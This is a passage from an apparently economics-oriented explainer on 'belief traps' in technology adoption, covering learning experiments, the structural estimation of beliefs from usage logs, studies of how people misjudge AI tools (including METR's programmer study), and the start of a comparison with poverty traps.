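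A planner who cares about many users may want more trials even when every user plans perfectly. Suppose the tool is either good for all 100 colleagues or bad for all of them, and they hear about each other's results. If one colleague tries it and it is good, all 100 benefit from the next use onwards. The trial is then worth 11p − 1 + 9,000p to the group, so someone should try the tool if p is at least 1/9,011. A colleague acting alone and for herself should try it only if p is at least 1/101.

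Even when p is above 1/101, a trial may not happen. A user who expects a colleague to go first can wait one turn and learn the result without trying the technology herself. Waiting is worth 90p and trying is worth 101p − 1, so she prefers to wait unless p is at least 1/11. So people who look far ahead but count on others to experiment act as if they were myopic.

If one person's results don't help predict another's, a planner would want more trials than people choose only if people discount the future too heavily or underrate the tool to begin with. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* also describes a case of shared pessimism, in which commuters choose between a road with a known delay of one half and another that they expect to be worse. If their discount factor is below one third, nobody ever tries the second road, even though it would have no delay if it were empty.

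### Do people explore enough?

In laboratory studies, people often stop learning before they find the best way of choosing. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". Their participants saw pictures of bees that differed in four features, such as the number of legs or the pattern on the body, and decided whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous bee lost 3. A quarter of the bees were dangerous, and these shared a particular combination of two features. Avoiding a bee left the score unchanged, but participants then did not learn whether it was dangerous.

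Fewer than 25% of these participants learned the full rule. Most relied on one feature, for example avoiding every bee with six legs, and so missed a third of the friendly ones. In a comparison group that learned what each bee was even after avoiding it, most people found the full rule. Both groups saw the same number of bees, but the first group learned nothing about the ones they avoided. The hot stove effect works the same way, except that here a bad experience with one bee led people to avoid others that shared a feature with it. The trap also persisted through several changes to the experiment that Rich and Gureckis had expected to weaken it.

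*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) repeated the task online with 215 American adults, who saw eight rounds of 16 bees and then took a test without feedback. Of those who got feedback only on the bees they approached, 39% used a one-feature rule in the test. Feedback on every bee roughly quadrupled the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule. A direct replication by Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023 also succeeded, with an effect size of 0.46 standard deviations against 0.60 in the original, according to FORRT, a project that keeps records of replications.

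These experiments compare people with the best possible rule for choosing bees. That is a stricter standard than the best plan for someone who does not yet know the rule, but the payoffs allow a rough comparison with that plan. A one-feature rule earns 8 points per round and the full rule earns 12. Suppose someone using a one-feature rule doubts it in the third round and approaches all eight bees she has been avoiding. Four are friendly and four dangerous, so she loses 8 points, but knowing the full rule would then earn her 20 more over the remaining five rounds. If she were sure all eight were dangerous, however, she would expect to lose 24 points and learn nothing.

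She can approach one of the eight and go on to the rest only if it proves friendly. This is worth doing on average if she thinks there is an even chance that her rule has exceptions. Participants knew that a bee's features predicted whether it was dangerous, but Li and colleagues did not measure how likely participants thought exceptions were. The results are therefore good evidence that learning from their own choices leads people to lasting false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people explore less than they should.

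Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees were dangerous and took away 1 point each, while the rest gave 3. People then fell into the trap far less often. In the test, their odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were eight times those of people who faced mostly friendly bees. The researchers suggest that the frequent losses made people pay closer attention, but there may also be a simpler explanation. With the payoffs reversed, someone who uses a one-feature rule approaches four dangerous bees in every round and loses a point on each, so she keeps seeing that the rule is wrong. When most bees are friendly, the one-feature rule makes her avoid some good bees, and she never finds out that they were good.

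Adults may be especially prone to stopping too soon. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, gave children and adults a similar choice between approaching and avoiding. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the structure of the task better. Exploring can lose points in such tasks, so the adults' caution may partly reflect a greater concern with earning them.

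In five experiments, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*) found that most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner use the best rule. Liu et al. (2025) report from earlier studies that people in this kind of trap often fail to notice when payoffs change, as happens when a tool improves.

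## How can researchers estimate beliefs from records of use?

In the bee experiments, the researchers knew which bees were dangerous and what each participant had learned about them. An economist studying a real tool usually has only a log, such as a browsing history or a shopper's receipts. The log records what people chose and when, but not what they expected, how good each result was, or what the tool would have been worth to those who gave it up.

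Like Rosa's log, a log with three entries (chatbot, search engine, search engine) could come from someone in a belief trap or from an informed rejecter. Researchers weigh these possibilities with a structural learning model, which infers unobserved beliefs and learning from the sequence of a person's choices. They write down a full account of how beliefs form and lead to choices, then look for the version that makes the logs most probable.

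### From a log to an estimate

Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, developed a practical way to estimate beliefs from shoppers' brand choices, and Ma and colleagues apply a version of it to ChatGPT. The researcher assumes that beliefs and signals are normally distributed, that people learn by Bayes' rule, and that they follow a choice rule, usually logit. Because the signals weren't recorded, a computer draws many possible signal histories at random.

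Suppose a researcher wants to estimate v from the three-entry log and already knows that m and c are both 0 and that τ² and σ² are both 4. Because m equals c, the user opens the chatbot on the first occasion with a probability of 50%. The researcher tries v = 1, and the computer draws three possible signals: −1, 1 and 3. The user's one signal gets a weight of one half, so these would leave her belief at −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. The chance that she then picks the search engine twice would be 39%, 14% or 3%. Averaging these three chances and multiplying by the 50% for the first choice gives the log a probability of about 9% if v = 1.

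If the researcher tries v = −1 instead, the same random draws become −3, −1 and 1, and the probability rises to 20%. The log therefore fits a poor chatbot about twice as well as a good one, which is weak evidence from a single user. With thousands of users, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the logs together, and small differences accumulate. The researcher then searches for the unknown values that, together, make the logs most likely, a method called maximum simulated likelihood. Real studies use more than three draws, and Ma and colleagues use 100.

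Estimation takes much more computation if the researcher assumes that people are forward-looking. The choice rule must then include the value of what people would learn from a trial, and the computer has to solve the whole planning problem again for every set of parameter values it tries. Erdem and Keane made this feasible by solving the problem for a random sample of possible beliefs and interpolating for the rest.

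Beliefs are also harder to estimate when the records begin after people have started using a product. Someone who likes a brand has probably bought it often by then, so her first recorded purchases are not those of a beginner. Erdem and Keane had three years of data and used the first two only to estimate what each household already believed. Researchers who study a new product can avoid the problem by recording its use from launch.

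### What the pattern of choices reveals

Before people have used the tool, their choices depend on the gap between the prior mean and the alternative, m − c. If newcomers choose the tool on 20% of occasions, a logit choice model puts this gap at about −1.4. After hundreds of uses, a person's belief is close to the true value, so the long-run share of use gives v − c. How quickly use moves from the newcomers' share to the long-run share shows how fast people learn. If their average belief has moved halfway from m to v after four uses, σ² is four times τ².

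Only the differences between m, v and c affect choices, so adding 10 to all three leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers therefore cannot estimate all three from the log and have to fix one of them. Ma and colleagues set the prior mean to zero, and Erdem and Keane set the quality of one brand to 1. This is harmless because it only sets the reference point for the other values.

Giving everyone the same prior mean is a stronger assumption. In the ChatGPT model, the starting gap m − c differs only between two hidden groups of users, so old and young users in the same group start with the same expectations. If older people expected less, researchers using the model could mistake their low expectations for a lower true value or slower learning.

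The two variances raise a similar problem, because the learning speed depends only on their ratio. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) derives the same result for studies that give people a fact and measure how far their beliefs move. Raising τ² and σ² in proportion does not change the average belief after any number of uses, but it makes people less likely to use the technology again after an unlucky signal. Suppose that m, v and c are all 0 and σ² is four times τ². If τ² is 1, a first signal one standard deviation below average lowers the chance of use from 50% to 40%. If τ² is 55, an equally unlucky signal lowers it to 5%.

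The spread of choices between users therefore gives some information about the size of the variances, but differences in users' true values also produce a spread. Ma and colleagues fixed τ² because the data cannot determine both variances, and they report similar results for other values of τ². The assumption affects the trap rate more than the average learning speed, because it determines how strongly a few bad results can discourage someone from using the technology.

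The true value v is hardest to estimate for people who may be trapped, because long-run choices reveal it only for those who keep using the tool. Rosa's record after she quit is just as steady as a continuing user's, but it reflects her belief of 0.3, not the true value of 0.8. The researcher has to infer what the chatbot would have been worth to her from similar people who kept using it. Ma and colleagues let the true value depend on education, age, sex, race, occupation, English literacy and which hidden group a user belongs to. If people like Rosa on these measures found the chatbot useful, the model classifies her as trapped, but she may be an informed rejecter if she differs from them in a way that nobody recorded.

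### Detergent, ulcer drugs and yogurt

Erdem and Keane studied the liquid detergent purchases of 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, using 51 weeks of supermarket records from the late 1980s. Meters on the households' televisions recorded which advertisements they saw. Three of the seven brands were new, so even experienced shoppers had something to learn. According to *Learning Models*, a survey of this literature by Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), the estimates imply that households held fairly firm beliefs about new brands from the start and learned much more from using a detergent than from seeing an advertisement.

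Erdem and Keane then simulated a campaign that raised a household's weekly chance of seeing an advertisement for the brand Surf from 23% to 70%. Surf's market share hardly changed for about four months, but the effect was substantial after seven or eight. So weak evidence from outside can change a firm belief, but only if it continues. The estimates could not show that shoppers underrated new brands in general, because the researchers had trouble estimating the prior mean and set it equal to the average true quality of all brands.

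The detergent data also provided little evidence of whether shoppers looked ahead. Erdem and Keane estimated a weekly discount factor of 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. The range within one standard error corresponds to yearly factors from about 0.4 to 3, so they fixed the weekly factor at 0.995. The forward-looking model fitted only slightly better than the myopic one. As Ching and colleagues point out, the two kinds of shopper behave almost alike in a familiar market, where a trial teaches little. Researchers can't tell from a log of such a market whether someone who stopped early had weighed the future benefit of another trial.

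New patients have more to learn. *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand* (Crawford and Shum, 2005) follows 34,972 people in Rome who began treatment for ulcers and related stomach complaints between 1990 and 1992. Doctors could choose between four leading drugs and a group of older ones, and nobody knew in advance which would suit a given patient. Researchers can infer what doctors expected from the first prescriptions and what had worked from choices late in long treatments.

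One prescription reduced the variance of a typical patient's belief about how well the leading drug, ranitidine, relieved symptoms from 2.48 to 0.70. That is a learning speed of about 70%, compared with 20% for Daniel. Crawford and Shum also estimated that patients disliked risk, so a drug they had already taken had an advantage over drugs they hadn't tried.

In a simulation where patients knew from the start how well each drug suited them, ranitidine's market share fell from 60% to 22%, and the average patient took 1.9 different drugs instead of 1.4. Patients were only about 9% better off by the researchers' measure. Forcing patients to stay on their first drug made them about 6% worse off. Many patients stayed with a drug that was not their best match, but most of them lost little by it. This is not quite a belief trap, because someone can judge an untried drug correctly on average and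 still avoid it because it is risky.

Crawford and Shum assumed that doctors' prior beliefs were right on average, which rules out the possibility that doctors were too pessimistic as a group. They relaxed the assumption for omeprazole, a new kind of drug that entered the market in 1990. The estimated prior belief about its power to cure started slightly below zero and was clearly positive by the end of 1992, as one would expect if doctors had underrated it at first. But the early estimates are too imprecise to show whether they had, because the standard errors are larger than the estimates themselves.

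In *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, Ackerberg (2003) used data from a panel of grocery shoppers to test whether advertisements for a new yogurt informed people about it or simply made it more attractive. An advertisement that only informs should lose its effect on people who already know the product, while one that adds prestige should still affect them. Ackerberg found a strong informative effect and no significant prestige effect.

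Ackerberg's model assumes that a shopper learns exactly how much they like the yogurt from one purchase. That is plausible for yogurt, but it means nobody who has tried the product can underrate it. Only people who have never tried it can be in a belief trap, and advertising can reach them. If a researcher made the same assumption about a chatbot, the model would rule out Rosa's mistake and classify her as an informed rejecter.

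### Other explanations for the same log

A model that fits the data well may still give the wrong explanation. Suppose that half of a population uses a chatbot on 90% of occasions and the other half on 10%, and that nobody learns anything. Of the people who use it on the first occasion, 82% will use it on the second, compared with 18% of those who don't. This gap arises because most of the first-occasion users come from the high-use group, although it looks as if the first use persuaded them.

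The econometrician Gary Chamberlain showed in 1984 that there is no general way to separate the effects of past choices from fixed differences between people. According to Ching and colleagues, some pattern of fixed differences can always reproduce what looks like an effect of past choices. Usage records can therefore provide evidence of learning only under assumptions that limit how people may differ. Habit and falling costs can also look like learning in these records.

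| Explanation | Why use rises in the log | What would tell it apart from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Each use makes the next one more likely | The latest use still matters after hundreds of earlier ones |
| Falling costs | The tool becomes cheaper or easier for everyone | People with no new evidence about its value also use it more |
| Differences between people | Keen users make up a growing share of the sample | A trial given to people at random has no lasting effect |

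Researchers have used grocery purchases to distinguish learning from habit. Under Bayes' rule, beliefs depend only on the number of past uses and their results, while a habit should depend most on what someone did recently. Erdem and Keane compared their learning model with an older formula that predicts purchases from past ones, giving recent purchases the most weight. The learning model fitted clearly better, although it imposes a stricter pattern on the data.

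That comparison leaves out the possibility that both forces operate. A later study by Matthew Osborne, which Ching and colleagues review, allowed for both learning and switching costs and found evidence of each among buyers of laundry detergent. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi found in 2010 that the influence of the last purchase on the next did not fade as buyers of margarine and frozen orange juice gained experience. They took this as evidence against learning. Ching and colleagues reply that the test can miss learning, because a new buyer is more likely to buy again after a good experience and less likely to after a bad one, and the two effects can cancel out.

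Sometimes researchers can't choose between models by how well they fit the data. In one case, a model in which shoppers learn about quality and a model in which they stock up during sales fitted essentially the same purchase records about equally well, and predicted similar responses to price cuts.

Choices are also a poor guide to how people revise their beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which participants chose between two answers, and notes that many different beliefs lead to the same answers. A person who follows Bayes' rule but chooses erratically can look almost the same as one who chooses precisely but gives the evidence too little weight. The difference matters for someone like Rosa, because better evidence would help her more if she chooses erratically than if she gives evidence too little weight.

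### Asking people what they believe

Some researchers ask farmers about their beliefs directly instead of inferring them from records of use. Tjernström and Gars (2019) argue in *Seeds of Uncertainty* that inferring learning from behaviour rests on assumptions about expectations that nobody can check. They surveyed 1,800 farming households in Kenya during a trial of a new hybrid maize. Each farmer named the worst and best harvests they could imagine on their best field, and a tablet divided the range into five equal parts. The farmer then spread 20 beans over the five parts, one bean for each of the next 20 years. The beans show the average harvest a farmer expects and how much they expect it to vary from year to year, without any assumption about what the farmer planted or why.

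The company held information sessions in about half of the villages, which the researchers chose at random, and gave farmers there a 250-gram pack of seed to try. These farmers came to expect more from hybrid seed than farmers in the other villages did. Because the choice of villages was random, fixed differences between farmers cannot explain this gap, as they could in a purchase log. Tjernström and Gars also found that farmers who expected more from hybrids were more likely to plant them. To separate the effect of beliefs from other differences between farmers, the researchers used a soil property that raises the yield advantage of hybrids and that past farming hardly alters.

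The method also has gaps. The first survey took place after the farmers had harvested their sample plots, so it did not record what they believed before the trial. The researchers could compare villages but could not measure how much the trial had changed any one farmer's beliefs. Farmers described the harvest they expected from whichever hybrid they preferred, which was not necessarily the one in the trial pack.

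To identify a belief trap, researchers need to know both how valuable a person thinks a tool is and how valuable it actually is to them. Rosa could have told a researcher how low she rated the chatbot, but not its actual value to her. Logs from people who kept using the tool can help estimate that value, as can a forced trial. Asking people also works better for harvests, which farmers can weigh, than for the value of a chatbot's answers.

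The two kinds of evidence work best together. Erdem, Keane and two colleagues combined them in a 2005 study of people deciding which computer to buy, described by Ching and colleagues. Besides the purchases, they had each person's ratings of the brands at several points before buying. If ratings moved a lot after people consulted a certain source, the researchers could infer that people trusted it. Computers were getting cheaper every month, so buyers could wait either to learn more or to save money, and the ratings helped the researchers separate these reasons. Their simulations suggested that people delayed more to learn than to save money. The browsing records that Ma and colleagues use contain no such ratings, so they infer every belief from what people clicked.

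## Why do people misjudge a tool even after trying it?

So far, each use of a tool has given the person a signal that is right on average, so a long enough trial would have corrected Rosa's and Daniel's mistakes. But people can misread their results, and then more use may not correct their beliefs.

Suppose Daniel's chatbot still saves him one minute per use, but he counts each result as a minute and a half worse than it was, perhaps because he remembers the time he spent checking the answer and forgets how long a search would have taken. His signals now average −0.5 instead of 1, and he is certain to give up the chatbot eventually, after six or seven uses on average. If his employer made him continue for 100 uses, he would end up believing that it wastes about 0.46 minutes per use. He would stop as soon as he was free to, and a researcher who relied on the forced trial would mistake him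 for an informed rejecter. If he counted each result as only half a minute worse than it was, his chance of ever giving up the chatbot would still rise from about 20% to about 45%.

People can also misread results in a tool's favour. Someone who overrates a bad tool but reads its results accurately soon finds out, because they use it. But if the chatbot wasted a minute per use and Daniel counted each result as a minute and a half better than it was, he would probably keep using it indefinitely.

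### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people misread AI's results because they judge it as they would a person. Suppose a competent bookkeeper gets 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard ones right, while an incompetent one gets 80% and 20%. You hire a bookkeeper and think either kind is equally likely. A mistake on a hard sum lowers the chance that you hired a competent one from a half to a third, while a mistake on an easy sum lowers it to about 5%.

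This is sound reasoning about people, because someone who fails at easy tasks usually fails at hard ones too. An AI system may fail at something a child can do and still be good at work that defeats most adults. Dreyfuss and Raux use the name human projection for the habit of assuming otherwise. In their model, the difficulty a person thinks a task has for AI is

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

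where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

To test the idea, they gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test in August 2023. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average adult, and its errors were unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. They then asked 911 people to predict its answers, who expected it to solve about 90% of the problems that humans found easiest and 65% of the hardest. They therefore overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

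Each participant next saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised a prediction about another. Failures lowered predictions more when the problem was easy for humans, and successes raised them more when the problem was hard. Difficulty had a modest effect after failures. The researchers estimated that a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered predictions by about five percentage points more than a failure on one of the hardest. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large after successes.

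Dreyfuss and Raux also work out where such a person ends up after many results. In their model, a firm gives easy and hard tasks either to people or to AI, and learns about the AI only from the tasks it gives to it. They look for choices that sustain themselves, meaning that the choice is best given the firm's belief, and the belief is the best explanation the firm can find for the results it sees. With full projection (λ = 1), three things follow:

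- Never using the AI always sustains itself, because the firm sees no results that could contradict a low opinion.
- Using the AI for only one kind of task never does. If the AI beats people at hard tasks, the firm infers that it is more able than people, and so gives it the easy tasks as well. If the AI does worse than people at the tasks it has, the firm drops it altogether.
- Using the AI for everything sustains itself if its success rates on the two kinds of task, taken together, are high enough.

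The first result is the ordinary belief trap, which does not depend on projection. Projection can also trap a firm. If its AI is excellent at one job and poor at another, the firm may abandon it for both, even after seeing plenty of results.

An experiment tested the opposite mistake, using AI for too much. Participants chose between a person and an AI system 60 times, 30 for grade-school problems and 30 for high-school problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants saw the result of each choice, and at the end they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. Of the 59 people who dealt with a friendly assistant called Morgan, 55% chose this and 34% gave the AI every problem. Of the 58 who dealt with the same system presented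 as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave the AI every problem.

The first difference also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, but the second did not. Dreyfuss and Raux attributed this to participants misjudging which problems were hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later sample. Because they also set the success rates to make over-adoption likely, the experiment gives little idea of how often people use AI too little. With these rates, using the AI for all 20 final problems would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for never using it.

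The evidence on people who turn away from AI comes from Dewey, a chatbot for parents that answers each question by picking from a library of answers humans have checked. Sometimes it picks an answer to the wrong question. One parent who asked which brand of car seat to buy got advice on where to put the seat in the car, and another got advice on baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents three helpful exchanges and then two useless ones. The errors were about equally useless, but one group saw errors a person might have made and the other saw stranger ones.

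The strange errors reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Among parents who saw strange errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a collection of articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable errors. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. This last difference is less certain than the others because only about six people in the first group and fifteen in the second used it.

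Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern but did not. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors that fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

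Participants in this experiment saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid, and its errors followed a simple pattern. Parents who get a strange answer from a chatbot have neither a summary nor a simple pattern to help them judge it. Even so, the result suggests that people react less harshly to odd mistakes when they can see where a tool tends to go wrong.

### One bad job spoils the next

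A chatbot does many jobs, and people form an opinion of it as a whole. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the experiment in which people revised their beliefs half as fast as they should have, also measured how far an opinion from one job spreads to the next. Each of its 240 participants worked through ten rounds of checking grammar, ten of planning travel and ten of answering questions about pictures, in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy in advance at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

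People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. The researchers treat any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is strict, since some carry-over is sensible if a system that is bad at one thing tends to be worse at others, and participants had no way to know that this was not the case here. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives a better reason to suspect a mistake, because people in that study expected an AI system's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they were not.

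Carry-over lets a belief trap spread from one job to another. Someone who first tries a chatbot on the job it does worst may never try it on the job it does best. This could not happen in the experiment, because participants saw the AI's answer and the correct answer in every round, even when they answered themselves.

People may also misjudge a tool because they update their beliefs too slowly. To measure this, the researchers asked people in advance what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, which showed how firmly each person held their opinion. They then compared each later change in belief with the change Bayes' rule required, given that firmness. The bids for diagrams also suggest slow updating. As the number of errors rose from one to five, the success rate participants had watched fell from 90% to 50%. That would reduce the expected prize by 20 cents, but the average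 bid fell by only 6 cents.

This caution makes people slower to give up a tool and slower to come back to it, and the first effect can be large. If Daniel overestimated how noisy results are and gave his first result half the weight it deserves, his loss limit would rise from 2 minutes to 4.5, and his chance of ever giving up a good chatbot would fall from about 20% to about 6%. He would also keep using a bad chatbot for longer.

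### Doubt about oneself

A harvest depends on the farmer as well as the seed, so farmers who misjudge themselves will misjudge their seed. Suppose a farmer's skill adds five bags to his harvest and his old seed adds another five. He sees only the total of ten. If he thinks his skill adds three bags, he concludes that the old seed adds seven, so a new seed that he rightly expects to add six looks worse. If he thinks his skill adds seven, he concludes that the old seed adds only three and wants to try the new one. The economists Hestermann and Le Yaouanq developed a theory along these lines in 2021. It implies that overconfident people experiment, gather evidence and gradually correct themselves, while underconfident people keep their old tools and their mistaken beliefs.

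*Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap* (Tyack, Arouna and colleagues, 2025) looked for this difference among 1,957 rice farmers in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali. Farmers answered seven questions about weather and farming, then guessed how many they had got right. Later, each farmer named the most they would pay for a kit with 25 grams of drought-tolerant seed and the equipment to compare it with their own seed on two small plots. A dice roll set the price, and farmers bought the kit if the price was no higher than their bid, so they could not gain by misstating the most they would pay.

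Farmers who had underrated their score by at least two questions bid 96 CFA francs less than farmers who had judged it about right, roughly 10% of the median bid of 1,000 francs. Farmers who had overrated their score did not bid significantly more or less than those who had judged it well. If the kits were sold at cost, about 800 francs, around 10% fewer underconfident farmers would buy one. Women were more often underconfident than men.

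These are correlations, because the researchers did not change anyone's confidence. When they simply asked farmers whether they would set aside land for a drought-tolerant variety, underconfident farmers were a little less willing to set aside a tenth of their land, but no less willing to set aside half or all of it. Underconfident farmers also tended to rate their current variety below average, whereas the theory implies that they should overrate it. The evidence that underconfident farmers pay less to experiment is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

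Self-confidence can also have the opposite effect. In the experiment with grammar, travel and pictures, among people who thought the AI equally accurate, those who trusted their own answers more handed it fewer rounds. The alternative there was the person's own work, so self-confidence raised c. But rice seed is worth nothing without the farmer's skill, so self-confidence raises the value of trying it.

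Doctors who implant defibrillators are in the same position as the farmers, because the device helps patients more when the doctor is skilled. Comin, Skinner and Staiger (2022), in *Overconfidence and Technology Adoption in Health Care*, studied the use of these devices, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, among older Americans with heart failure. Use spread quickly from 2002 to 2006 and then declined. The researchers inferred how skilled a hospital's doctors believed they were from how often they implanted the device. They inferred the doctors' actual skill from how many of their patients died, after adjusting for how ill the patients had been.

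By these estimates, most doctors overrated their skill. Differences in overconfidence explain two thirds of the variation in use between hospitals, and misjudgement cut the net benefit of the devices by 40%. The error shrank over time, as expected when people keep using a tool, but it took about three years to halve. At that rate, a fifth of it would remain after seven years.

Other causes may have contributed. The researchers attribute about a third of the average initial bias to doctors' private benefit from implanting the devices, such as fees. Medicare, the public insurer that paid for the operations, also cracked down in these years on hospitals that billed for patients outside the guidelines, which would also lower use. The learning model accounts for about two thirds of the decline up to 2013.

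### Overlooked and wrongly blamed causes

Sometimes people have all the evidence they need but do not look at it. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2012), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in Bali, who regrow their crop by tying pieces of the last harvest, called pods, to lines in shallow water. Although the farmers had about 18 years of experience on average, 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not even guess what size was best. Nearly all of them knew the distance between their lines.

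Trials on the plots of 117 farmers measured how much income this lost them. Among farmers whose own pods the researchers sorted by size, the median farmer could have earned about 7% more by always using the best size instead of the average one. In trials that tested a wider range of weights, the median gain was about 38%. Both figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used the same data to pick the best size and to measure its advantage. Farmers did notice the spacing of pods, and most already used the better of the two distances tested.

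Farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial plots, so they saw every result, but they changed nothing afterwards. A few months later, the researchers gave each farmer a short table of their own results by pod size. The share who reported changing their methods then rose by 16 percentage points relative to farmers outside the trial. Measured pod size rose by about 7 grams from an average of 105, a marginally significant change. The table contained no new data, but it drew attention to something the farmers had been ignoring. In the researchers' model, people who think something doesn't matter don't make the effort to watch it, so they never find out that it does.

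The same model applies to the decision to adopt a technology. Some technologies work well only if the user gets a particular detail right. A person who overlooks the detail will set it more or less at random, get poor results and give up. Someone who has seen an expert use the tool may expect to do equally well and then be disappointed. Rosa would be in this position if her letters came out stiff because she never told the chatbot whom she was writing to. She would be right about the results she gets but would underestimate what the chatbot could do for her, and using it the same way again would only reinforce her low opinion.

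Farmers may also blame a bad result on the wrong cause. Many farmers in East Africa believe that local fertiliser is fake or diluted, although several studies have found nearly all of it to be good. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a belief can survive many seasons of use. If good fertiliser sometimes gives a poor harvest and bad fertiliser sometimes gives a good one, a farmer can mistake bad luck or bad management for bad fertiliser.

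A hypothetical example shows how a false belief can reinforce itself. Suppose a harvest is poor 40% of the time with good fertiliser and 80% with bad. Every bag on sale is good, but a farmer believes that 40% are bad. After a poor harvest, his belief implies a 57% chance that the bag was bad, so he counts it as bad. After a good harvest, it implies an 18% chance, so he counts the bag as good. Since 40% of his harvests are poor, he counts 40% of his bags as bad, just as he expected. His mistake is to use his existing belief to classify each bag and then treat the tally as evidence for that belief.

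Outside evidence can break this cycle. For *Restoring Trust* (2024), Michelson, Magomba and Maertens told farmers and sellers in Tanzania that tests had found the fertiliser in their markets to be good. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, a randomly chosen half of 100 markets received this information. Farmers in the informed markets came to think better of the fertiliser and bought more of it.

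### Gains that nobody can see

Daniel could judge his chatbot because, in the example, he knew how many minutes each use saved him. A real user would know how long a job took with the chatbot but would have to guess how long it would have taken without it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how wrong such guesses can be. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI tools.

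Programmers in one study expected AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Months of use had barely changed their belief, although they recorded their own working time. No one did the same task both with and without AI, so no single task could show them they were wrong. They may also have been judging effort instead of time, since a task can take longer and still feel easier.

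The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August, and in February 2026 it reported that returning programmers from the first study now needed about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed about 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable, largely because many programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and it thought the true gain was probably larger. A programmer who kept using the tools in 2025 because of a mistaken belief that they saved time would therefore have been well placed to benefit as they improved, while one who correctly measured the slowdown and gave up would have had to learn of the improvement without using them.

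### Which errors deepen a trap

| Error | Main effect | Does more use correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging AI by human standards of difficulty | A trap after a strange mistake, overuse after an impressive success | Only partly |
| Carrying an opinion from one job to another | A trap or overuse, depending on which job comes first | Yes, if the person tries the other job |
| Updating too slowly | Fewer traps, but longer ones; longer overuse | Yes, slowly |
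| Doubting one's own skill | A trap | Perhaps, but the person is less likely to try |
| Overrating one's own skill | Overuse | Yes, over several years in the case of doctors |
| Overlooking how to use the tool well | A trap | No |
| Blaming the tool for bad luck | A trap | Not reliably |
| Overestimating the time saved | Overuse | Not without a comparison |

If use can correct people's errors about a tool, underrating it does more lasting harm than overrating it by the same amount. A doctor who overrates a tool keeps using it and collecting evidence, while a farmer who doubts one does not. But use doesn't correct overrating when people cannot see what they would have achieved without the tool. The programmers METR studied, for example, overrated AI throughout the study.

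Free trials are also limited, because using a tool does not correct every error people make about it. The seaweed farmers had a trial on their own plots but learned nothing from it until someone showed them which results to look at. East African farmers had used fertiliser for years but still needed laboratory tests, which they could not have run themselves, to correct their errors.

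## How far does the comparison with poverty traps hold?

If someone made Rosa use her chatbot for long enough, she would probably keep using it on her own, unlike the farmers who distrust good fertiliser. Development economists make a similar prediction about households in a poverty trap, which Ma and colleagues compare to the belief trap. Economists have argued for decades about how to tell whether a poverty trap exists, and much of that argument also applies to beliefs.

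### How a poverty trap works

Suppose the best work open to a poor woman in a remote village is raising cattle. She needs at least one whole cow to start, and nobody will lend her the money. She works as a day labourer instead and earns too little ever to save the price of a cow. If she can reach the market only by cart, she needs a cart as well.

Economists describe poverty traps with a curve that gives a household's wealth next year for each level of wealth this year. Households grow richer where the curve lies above the 45-degree line, on which wealth is the same in both years, and poorer where it lies below. In a poverty trap, the curve is S-shaped and crosses the line three times. Households return to the outer two crossings, one poor and one richer, after small disturbances. The middle crossing is the threshold, and households on either side move away from it.

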